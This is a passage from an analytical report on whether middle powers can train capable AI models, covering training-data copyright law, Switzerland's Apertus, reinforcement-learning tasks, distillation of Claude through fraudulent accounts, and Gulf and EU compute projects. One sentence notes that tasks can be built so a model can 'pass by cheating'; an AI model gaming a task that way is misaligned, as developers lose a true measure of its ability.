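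A 2019 EU directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. The opt-out for online works has to be machine-readable, and many owners use robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone. Universities and other research organisations may mine works for scientific research even if the owner has opted out, but it is much less clear that they could then commercially release a model trained on those works.

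Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. According to the act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. A European laboratory that moved its training run to Tokyo would still have this duty when it sold the model in the EU.

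The rules differ a good deal elsewhere:

| Place | Can a commercial developer train on copyrighted work without permission? |
|---|---|
| EU | Yes, unless the owner has opted out |
| Japan | Generally yes, unless it would unreasonably harm the owner |
| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access, and a contract can't forbid it |
| Britain | Generally no, because the exception covers only non-commercial research |
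| United States | Sometimes, because courts decide case by case what counts as "fair use" |

In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, in return for royalties.

Copyright mistakes can be expensive. In 2025, an American judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, which is more than seven times what a fast follower spent on research compute in a year. But a government that finds its own copyright law too strict can change it, despite some political opposition, while it can't change another country's export licensing rules.

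Models seem to lose little general knowledge when their training data respects opt-outs. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper that found the loss was close to zero. But the paper covered only small models, and it found that leaving out the major publishers made them worse at biomedicine.

### Apertus

Apertus is the best public test of how far a developer can get within such limits. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built it and published its weights, data and code. The team designed the model to comply with the EU AI Act's data rules, even though Switzerland isn't in the EU.

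The larger version has 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the text in languages other than English. Swissinfo cites estimates of only around 10 percent for other current models. Training took 6.74×10^24 FLOP, about a fifteenth of the 10^26 FLOP run priced earlier, and about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. Those compute and chip-hour figures imply utilisation of about 32 percent, as good as the rate assumed earlier for a competent team. Allowing for failures and other overheads, the team thinks it could repeat the run in 90 days on 4,096 chips, which implies utilisation of about 21 percent.

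The team removed several kinds of material:

- It checked the robots.txt files of up to two million of the largest web domains in January 2025 and deleted everything their owners now blocked, including pages crawled as far back as 2013. This cost about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the rest.
- In nine languages, it dropped the 5 percent of documents that its software rated most toxic.
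- It replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers.
- It kept only code and post-training examples whose licences allowed reuse.

The team also tried to stop the model from memorising what remained. A model in ordinary pre-training learns to predict every token, but the "Goldfish" method skips about 2 percent of them, chosen by a calculation on the 50 preceding tokens. The same tokens are therefore skipped each time an identical passage appears, and the model never learns to predict them. This worked even for passages that the model saw 128 times. It failed for famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, because copies with slightly different wording have different tokens skipped, so the model can learn from one copy what is skipped in another.

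Whether a model has memorised its training data could matter legally. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models infringed copyright by memorising song lyrics, and that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover this.

Llama 3.3 is a good comparison, because Meta trained it with the same number of parameters and about the same number of tokens. OLMo 2 is a smaller, mostly English model from an American institute that also publishes its data. These are the instruction-tuned versions' scores, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues report them:

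| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 77.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 44.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 95.8 | 69.0 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 71.9 | 52.9 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 62.2 |
| Translation from Romansh to German | 44.7 | 35.6 | – |

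Llama beats Apertus even on questions about Switzerland, although only about 8 percent of Llama 3's pre-training data was in languages other than English. General ability seems to have made up for the lack of local text. The exception is Romansh, where Apertus's extra data clearly helped.

Legal limits explain only part of the gap. OLMo beats Apertus in mathematics with less than half the parameters, and the Apertus team notes that most rival models had gone through reinforcement learning, which Apertus had not. The team also measured the effect of licence filtering on its post-training data. The average score across 13 tests fell by almost 7 percent, but the whole drop came from two versions of one knowledge test. The other 11 scores averaged 45.5 before filtering and 45.6 after.

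An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched in September 2025. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It can process images and reason before answering, and the team trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). *Apertus 1.5* (2026), by the Zurich digital agency Liip, tests Apertus against a commercial model in a service that answers residents' questions. On one quality measure, Apertus improved from 40 to 59 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached 87.

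One of the project's leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus never aimed to compete with frontier models. Apertus therefore doesn't show what a better-funded team could do under the same rules.

### Tasks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that software can check. These tasks are often set in an "environment", such as a copy of a software project where the model has to fix a bug and pass the tests. The leading labs build these tasks themselves or buy them from specialist companies, which hire programmers, lawyers and doctors to write them, and few of the best are public.

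Suppliers told Epoch AI in early 2026 that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, ten thousand tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million, which a fast follower could afford. The leaders buy on a larger scale. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

Developers can also generate tasks with AI. DeepSeek made more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts this way for its V3.2 model in 2025. A newcomer with money can therefore make up for most of what it lacks here, as long as someone on its staff can tell a good task from one that a model can pass by cheating.

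### Records of use

Companies with many customers learn where their models fail and use what they learn to improve them. In 2025 Cursor, an American code editor, handled more than 400 million requests a day for its feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trained the model by rewarding suggestions that programmers accepted and penalising those they rejected. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 percent more often.

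Companies rarely sell such records, and privacy law would often forbid it. Public substitutes are small and soon out of date. Apertus used about 300,000 conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to record their chats.

A government could give its own model to civil servants. If 100,000 officials each made ten requests a day, the laboratory would get a million requests a day, or 0.25% of Cursor's total. Many would be too confidential to train on. The rest would help improve a model that drafts official letters, but would be much less useful for one meant to compete with Claude at programming.

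### Distillation as a shortcut

A laboratory that lacks tasks or records of use can get some of their benefit from a stronger model's answers. In the simplest form of distillation, it collects a teacher model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model, the student, to make those answers more likely:

loss = −average of log P(teacher's answer | prompt)

P is the probability that the student gives that answer. Training lowers the loss, and with enough answers the loss is lowest when the student gives every answer as often as the teacher does, including the wrong ones.

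DeepSeek's 2025 results with R1 show both the value and the limit of training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. R1 solved 79.8 percent of problems from a hard mathematics competition. A much smaller model solved 72.6 percent when trained on R1's answers, but only 47 percent when trained by reinforcement learning alone.

A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher if its developer keeps only the answers that a checker confirms, combines several teachers, or adds its own reinforcement learning. But these steps require checkable tasks and computing power, which the developer hoped to save on by using a teacher.

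The largest known case involves MiniMax, the Chinese fast follower. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributes more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. MiniMax wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

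Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for export controls, so it has an interest in this story. But its evidence is fairly specific, and includes technical records and a match with MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax used a relatively large share of its research compute for final training runs, as Denain and Wu would expect of a follower, and they think the campaign fits that pattern. If each exchange cost 10 cents, all 13 million would have cost $1.3 million, less than one percent of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

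Anthropic considers the campaigns a violation of its terms of service, which, like OpenAI's, restrict building rival models. It also blocks suspicious accounts and is trying to make its models' answers less useful for distillation. A state-backed laboratory could hardly run thousands of fake accounts, and if it were caught, the whole country could lose access.

A middle power can legally distil from open-weight models whose licences permit it, as DeepSeek R1's does. The teacher model would be about four months behind the best closed models, and the student model would fall further behind while it trained.

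### When data would bind

Training data is unlikely to be what limits a government that wants one capable model. Web text is free, training tasks are for sale, and open-weight models can supply many of the missing answers. If the model has to work well in a language with little text, a lack of local data may limit its quality, but digitising an archive costs far less than building a data centre.

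A fast follower has to keep buying new training tasks as its model becomes able to do the old ones. Cheaper chips would help indirectly, by freeing money to buy them. Half-price chips would have saved MiniMax about $38 million in the first nine months of 2025, enough for 19,000 tasks at $2,000 each.

Training data is most likely to be the limiting factor when a country wants to keep pace with the leading AI companies. Those companies get usage data from the same customers who pay for their computing, so a lab without customers lacks both the data and the income. It could attract users by offering its model for free, and cheaper chips would let it serve perhaps a quarter more of them on the same budget, but it would be competing with better models that are also free.

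## Apply the test to the Gulf states

High chip prices are less of an obstacle for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia than for almost any other middle power. Both have large sovereign wealth funds, plenty of energy, and state-backed AI companies that plan to buy tens of thousands of chips. Neither has trained a frontier model, so they probably lack something other than money.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

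In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the Emirati and American governments announced 5 GW of data centres on a 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the deal gave the Emiratis access to Nvidia's chips in return for agreeing to cut AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

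The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will cost $30 billion. That cost is close to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for a gigawatt of total power, so the 1 GW may include cooling, which would leave roughly 710 to 830 MW for computing equipment.

G42 and its partners promised the first 200 MW for 2026. On November 17, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described it as due this year, so a cautious count of the campus's operating capacity is zero. The size of the first stage is also uncertain. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* puts it at 250 MW and notes that officials have also mentioned 300 and 500 MW.

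Most of the campus is for foreign customers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), its computing is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", hyperscalers being the largest cloud companies. The agreement reportedly let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which G42, an Emirati company, would get 20 percent and American companies would control the rest.

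### HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is HUMAIN. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51 percent of it, and the oil company Saudi Aramco owns 49 percent.

HUMAIN's targets have grown quickly. In May 2025 it planned up to 500 MW over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Six months later it announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States within three years. It now aims for 3 GW by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), from the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, reports plans for more than 6 GW.

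The projects with dates attached are much smaller:

| Project | Size | Status in late 2026 | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X systems | – | Running by August | HUMAIN's customers |
| Nvidia B300 systems | 14 MW, about 6,000 chips | Installation due to begin by the end of the year | – |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | 50 MW, about 15,000 chips | Due in June 2027, not yet final | An unnamed American customer |
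| Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | 20 MW, about 6,000 chips | Due in July or August 2027, not yet final | HUMAIN's cloud service |
| Riyadh data centre | 100 MW | Out to tender in October | – |

TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the AMD systems, EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the Nvidia figures, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) covers the Riyadh site. The three Nvidia installations total 84 MW, and 60 percent of that capacity would go to the American customer. The total is less than 3 percent of the 2030 target. HUMAIN has more freedom than G42 to decide who uses its chips, but it too is mainly building a business to rent them out.

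### The licences

In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. GMT8 Press' *The United States has authorized the export of advanced American semiconductor products* (2025) values 35,000 of these chips at about $1 billion.

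The first chips under the Emirati agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the two governments announced it. That shipment and the AMD systems running in Saudi Arabia are the strongest evidence that chips have reached either country under these deals.

The two countries' legal positions then diverged. In July 2026, BIS moved the Emirates out of Country Group D:4 and into a group made up mostly of close American allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) notes that the Emirates are the group's only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, and that Saudi Arabia is not in the group. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN therefore still needs licences.

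The change does not cover every Emirati buyer. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the following can now receive AI chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries

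The rule sets no maximum number of chips. Others can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

G42's deadline is the most important condition. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, G42 and Core42 must become US-headquartered companies by April or apply again to keep their status. Moving its headquarters would bring G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, under the CLOUD Act, the American law that makes some governments want their own data centres. If G42 stays Emirati, its status will depend on a new decision from Washington.

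That decision could be controversial. Senator Elizabeth Warren has attacked the July rule, citing the 49 percent stake that Sheikh Tahnoun bought in the Trump family's crypto company and reported concerns that technology could reach China.

### Are the licensed chips enough?

A GB300 performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so 35,000 of them match nearly 90,000 H100s. They could complete the 10^26 FLOP run priced earlier in about 45 days. A year-long programme built around that run needs between 47,000 and 111,000 H100s, so either company's licence could have supported one if the company devoted most of its chips to it. American permission has therefore not been the limiting factor in training a single strong model since November 2025.

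Permission matters more for the other two aims. A follower that started with 10,000 H100s and tripled its computing power every year would reach the 90,000 limit of such a licence in its third year. For a country that wanted to keep pace, that limit would be far too small from the start, because it is about 5 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. One OpenAI site alone should hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

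HUMAIN could reach its limit sooner. Its licence covers the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips. Its latest Nvidia plan comes to about 27,000 chips, including some from the newer Vera Rubin generation. If each Vera Rubin chip counts as two GB300s, the plan comes to the equivalent of 48,000, and HUMAIN would need a larger licence unless its American customer had one of its own.

Rental income also gives chip owners a reason not to train models. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, one company's full licensed allocation could earn about $1.5 billion a year. If a national laboratory used the chips, their owner would lose that income, and lower chip prices would not reduce the loss while rents stayed high.

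### Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

The Gulf's national models come mainly from research institutes. The Technology Innovation Institute, part of an Abu Dhabi government research council, makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The Saudi Data and AI Authority started ALLaM, a family of Arabic and English models that HUMAIN now uses in its chat service.

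Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so we can estimate the size of a run from the developers' published figures:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8×10^24 | 3.8% |
| Falcon-H1 34B (2025) | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7×10^24 | 3.7% |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0×10^24 | 5.0% |
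| ALLaM 7B (2024) | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.2×10^23 | 0.2% |

Falcon-H1 took no more computing power to train than Falcon 180B had two years earlier, although it performed much better for its size. Switzerland's Apertus took more than any of the Emirati models, so the Emirates' greater wealth had not bought a larger training run than Switzerland's by the end of 2025.

Some Gulf models also start from foreign ones. The first K2 Think, a reasoning model from September 2025, was built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and several versions of ALLaM started from Meta's Llama 2. K2-V2 was a step towards independence because MBZUAI trained it from scratch.

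K2-V2 used a twentieth of the computing of a 10^26 run, and its methods are a year old, which at Ho and colleagues' rate makes them a sixth as efficient as today's. Together, these leave it 120-fold short in effective computing. If the leaders' effective computing grows 24-fold a year, as in the earlier example, K2-V2 is roughly a year and a half behind the frontier. The gap could be larger, since this estimate assumes that MBZUAI had the best methods of 2025.

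### The people who would run it

The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100s, equivalent to about 1,300 H100s. The run priced earlier would use 50,000 H100s, almost 40 times as many. The institute's engineers have experience with large-scale training, but not at that scale.

The Emirates have recognised that they need to recruit abroad. In 2025, MBZUAI opened laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, where it can hire people who don't want to move to the Gulf. This may be the quickest way to get experienced staff, but it puts part of a national laboratory under foreign laws.

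The war with Iran has made it harder for Gulf states to recruit researchers. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that the conflict had been an "economic earthquake" for these states, which had long marketed themselves as safe havens. An experienced researcher who also has offers from London and San Francisco will probably take the war into account.

The institutes could also have a licensing problem. The Technology Innovation Institute may count as a government agency under the July rule, but MBZUAI looks more like a grantee, and neither is on the list of approved companies. An institute that doesn't qualify needs a licence, a place on the list, or a share of someone else's chips.

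### Is money really ample?

The Emirates have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade, including in AI, energy and manufacturing. That averages $140 billion a year, more than the $125 billion Leicht's proposed frontier lab would cost each year. It is also about a quarter of the Emirates' yearly GDP, which is a good reason to doubt that all the money will arrive. But even a small fraction of it would pay for a fast follower.

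Emirati money already funds other countries' AI. Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). MGX, Abu Dhabi's technology investment fund, is a partner in a large AI campus in France (Chatham House) and has considered a multi-billion-dollar deal for the data centre operator DayOne (Zawya, *Abu Dhabi's MGX weighs multi-billion deal for data centre operator DayOne*).

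These commitments could leave less money for a laboratory at home, but more likely they show that the Gulf states prefer investing abroad to building their own. Shares in OpenAI give them a stake in the frontier now, and investing in America helps them secure chips. When Washington approved G42's licence, the Emirati ambassador presented his country's investments in American data centres and chip factories as part of the same partnership (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

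Money is a tighter constraint for Saudi Arabia. At Epoch AI's price, 3 GW would cost about $114 billion to build and equip. The deal that brought Aramco into HUMAIN came with $2.6 billion for future investments, HUMAIN hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, and the National Infrastructure Fund agreed in November to lend up to $667 million. Together these would cover about 5 percent of the cost. Customers may bring their own chips, and the kingdom could find more money, but HUMAIN's funding is still limited.

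The $667 million consists of two loans. One provides up to $293 million for chips, covering about 25 MW. The other provides up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) takes this as a sign that grid connections are becoming the main bottleneck. The loans are weak evidence of that. Grid works cost about 1 percent as much as a gigawatt of data centre and take years to complete, so it would make sense for HUMAIN to pay for them early even if it expected chips to remain scarcer than grid connections.

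### Power, heat and missiles

At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). By that estimate, the first gigawatt would use about 5 percent of current demand, which is large but manageable for a country with nuclear, solar and gas power. The country has enough electricity for anything short of keeping pace with the leaders. A 10^26 FLOP training run needs a connection of only 80 to 90 MW.

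Gulf heat adds little to a data centre's cost. Suppose the summers raised the average power used for cooling and electrical losses from 14 to 30 percent of the computing load. A one-gigawatt site would use about 1 TWh more a year. At Epoch AI's electricity price, that costs $83 million, or 1 percent of the site's yearly cost. Water is cheaper. If the site evaporated 1.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour of computing, a common rule of thumb, it would need about 11 million cubic metres a year. That costs $11 million at $1 per cubic metre, a high price for desalinated water. The summer peak matters more, because every megawatt used for cooling leaves less of the grid connection for computing.

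Iran poses a greater danger. In March 2026, its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirates were revising them. The first phase is expected to continue with extra protection, while the other 4 GW will probably go to several sites around the country. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

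Spreading chips across sites would seriously hamper a training run that needed several gigawatts, but it would hardly affect a single 10^26 run, which could fit in a small part of one site. An attack mid-run could destroy the chips, but engineers could resume elsewhere if they had stored copies of the model abroad. Higher insurance premiums and nervous customers may be a bigger problem, and neither depends much on chip prices.

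### What half-price chips would change

In the Emirates, half-price chips would save a lot of money but probably add little national training capacity. By the earlier estimates, a gigawatt site would cost $7.4 billion less to equip, but most of the chips at the Abu Dhabi campus are for American companies. If G42 bought 100,000 chips a year, halving today's price of about $32,000 would save it $1.6 billion a year, about 1 percent of what the Emirates have promised to invest in the United States annually.

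HUMAIN would benefit more. If its $293 million loan pays only for chips, halving chip prices would let the loan cover 50 MW instead of 25 MW. MEED puts the construction contract for the 100 MW Riyadh site at about $1 billion, so housing the extra 25 MW would cost roughly $250 million. HUMAIN would have to find that money elsewhere, plus the cost of servers and networking. It would then have more computing power to rent out or use for ALLaM, as long as it stayed within its licence.

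A wider licence would do more for Saudi Arabia's plans. HUMAIN's figures imply about 2.3 kW per B300 chip, so the 35,000 similar chips its licence allows would use only about 80 MW. Using 3 GW would take about 1.3 million chips, 37 times the current limit. American customers could obtain some of the permissions themselves, but HUMAIN can't reach its target under the licence it received in 2025. In the Emirates, the most useful changes would be to remove G42's April deadline and put the two research institutes on the approved list.

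Neither change would supply people who have led a training run on 50,000 chips. Hiring twelve such people at $5 million each would cost $60 million, while half-price chips would save about $150 million a year on an 80 MW site. Both governments can afford to hire them at today's chip prices. Abu Dhabi could put them in a government agency, which needs no licence. Riyadh would have to reserve most of HUMAIN's licensed chips for them and give up the rent from those chips.

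## Apply the test to the European Union

The European Union already has a company, France's Mistral, that trains large models from scratch and sells them abroad. The EU is also far richer than the Gulf states, and most of its members currently need no American licence for chips. But no single government can direct that wealth to one laboratory, so the EU's main public project, its shared AI gigafactories, needs money from Brussels, national governments and private investors.

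### From InvestAI to a tender

In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). The plan initially called for four sites with around 100,000 chips each (ERA Portal Austria, *EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025). By June 2025, the Commission had received 76 informal, non-binding expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states (European Commission, *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025).

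The tender opened on July 30, 2026, with a larger plan. It would support up to seven sites with up to €10 billion of EU and national money, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) expects more than €20 billion of private investment on top. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set these minimum sizes and maximum EU contributions:

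| | Each of 4 medium sites | Each of 3 large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Chips after expansion (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money for the expansion | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

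Member states have to at least match the EU's contributions, which brings the total to €10 billion. But the €4 billion for expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, so only about a fifth of the public money is firm.

According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU and its members promise to use this money to buy computing time once a site is running. None of it is a grant for construction, which the private owners have to finance themselves. The first-phase payments run for five years. The arrangement resembles the lease that helped Anthropic borrow, except that the public purchases cover only a small part of each site's cost.

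The EU also won't pay more than 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networking make up about 63 percent of the cost of a data centre. At that share, the EU could pay about €540 million towards a €5 billion large site, well short of the €1 billion maximum. If all seven consortia built only the minimum and member states matched the EU exactly, public money would come to about €6.7 billion.

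The programme is running late. In October, the Commission moved the deadline for bids from November 12 to December 3 after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids alone means little, because consortia tend to submit large bids at the last moment. A second extension, in November, is more worrying. EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

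The Commission wants the gigafactories operating by mid-2028, according to *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Stan, 2026). The winners get up to 18 months to open after signing their contracts, so a medium site chosen in spring 2027 could open as late as autumn 2028. Expansion would take up to another year once the money was available.

### What €30 billion buys

The €30 billion of public and private money is worth about $34 billion (Shelton (2026), in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*). At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt:

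$34 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW ≈ 0.9 GW

The tender's minimum of 930 MW is almost the same, and its estimate of €4 billion to €5 billion per site matches Epoch AI's price for 120 to 150 MW. The budget therefore looks realistic for what the EU has requested.

If chips make up 39 percent of the cost and their price halves, a gigawatt costs 19.5 percent less:

$34 billion ÷ $30.6 billion per GW ≈ 1.1 GW

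OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. If that figure includes cooling, its computing equipment could draw roughly 1.4 to 1.6 GW, which is still more than the seven European sites could afford at half price. The European sites would reach full size in 2029 at the earliest, and by then OpenAI's New Mexico site alone should have more than eight times their combined minimum computing capacity. Consortia may install more than the minimum, but even 930 MW of current chips, which could provide up to about a million H100-equivalents, wouldn't close the gap.

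This programme therefore could not keep pace with the leaders at any plausible chip price, but it could complete a single strong training run. A large site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish the 10^26 FLOP run priced earlier in 39 days. With only the 40,000 it must have at opening, the site would take 98 days.

### Who gets the computing time

Many users would share each site, which is the obstacle to such a run. Public purchases at a large site in its first phase come to €400 million over five years, or about $91 million a year. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys 45 million chip-hours a year, about half of what the run needs. EuroHPC JU also plans to spend about 40 percent of that money on ready-made AI services for users such as public offices and small companies, leaving some 27 million chip-hours a year for developers. A laboratory that got all of those hours would need three and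 a half years to accumulate enough for the run.

Across all seven sites, first-phase purchases would average €400 million a year, enough for two such runs. But the EU and its members would have to agree to give most of the computing time to one developer, and the run would still have to happen at one site. The tender asks operators to provide one undivided block of chips for exceptionally large training jobs, but only on a "best-efforts" basis and while also serving paying customers.

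Those customers may be American, because the tender allows global cloud companies to act as anchor customers, the large early buyers that make a site profitable. It also exempts the services they run there from many of its sovereignty rules. Open Future points out that this could strengthen the companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. But the sites need customers to rent most of their chips, and few European companies could commit to renting tens of thousands. Operators have to plan for a broader European customer base over time, but this requirement would matter more if the tender reserved a fixed share of each site for European customers.

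The chips will be mostly American too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for access to hardware, but these don't reserve any of TSMC's scarce capacity. Operators who buy American chips must comply with any US restrictions on how they use them, according to preliminary slides from June (EuroHPC JU, *Info session AI Gigafactories*, 2026). A site can meet every European rule on ownership and data and still depend on the US government to allow its next delivery of chips.

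### JUPITER and OpenEuroLLM

Until the gigafactories open, Europe's largest public machine for AI is Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. It could repeat the training of Switzerland's Apertus in about 11 days. The 10^26 FLOP run would take about 160 days if every other user, including climate scientists and physicists, gave up the machine. A project with a tenth of JUPITER could do about 2×10^25 FLOP in a year, which is three times what Apertus used but only a fifth of the larger run.

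JUPITER can therefore train a useful national or European model and run many experiments, but it can't support a frontier programme, which by the earlier estimate would need at least about twice as many chips all year.

OpenEuroLLM is the best-known public attempt to use such machines for a shared model. About 20 universities, companies and computing centres started it in February 2025 to build open models that cover all the EU's official languages. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years, excluding computing time, which comes from EuroHPC's supercomputers. That is about €12 million a year, less than a tenth of what Z.ai spent on staff alone at its 2025 rate.

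With this money OpenEuroLLM can collect text in neglected languages, publish its methods and train models of moderate size. This work is valuable, especially for languages such as Maltese that commercial developers have little reason to prioritise. But the project lacks the staff and computing power to keep up with frontier developers, and dividing the work among 20 organisations makes quick decisions difficult. Half-price chips would help it little, because most of its own budget pays for people.

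### Mistral's distance from the frontier

Mistral is the nearest thing the EU has to a frontier developer. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. South Korea's Samsung led the round, which makes it a small private version of the pooling that Brookings proposes. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leads (Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, had led the previous round.

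Mistral has also begun to borrow, completing an $830 million loan in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs for its own 44 MW data centre south of Paris (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). It plans another data centre in Sweden in 2027 and wants 200 MW across Europe by the end of that year.

Mistral's revenue is small next to these plans. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that annualized revenue was more than $400 million, 20 times the figure a year earlier. Mistral's loan was about twice its yearly revenue, while Anthropic's loans were 5.5 times its own, so lenders do seem to be more careful with a smaller company that lacks Broadcom's backing.

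Mistral released a preview of its newest model, Large 4, on October 6 and published the weights on October 29. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 9,500 H100s. At 30 percent utilisation, that cluster could do about 2.2×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a little over a fifth of the 10^26 run.

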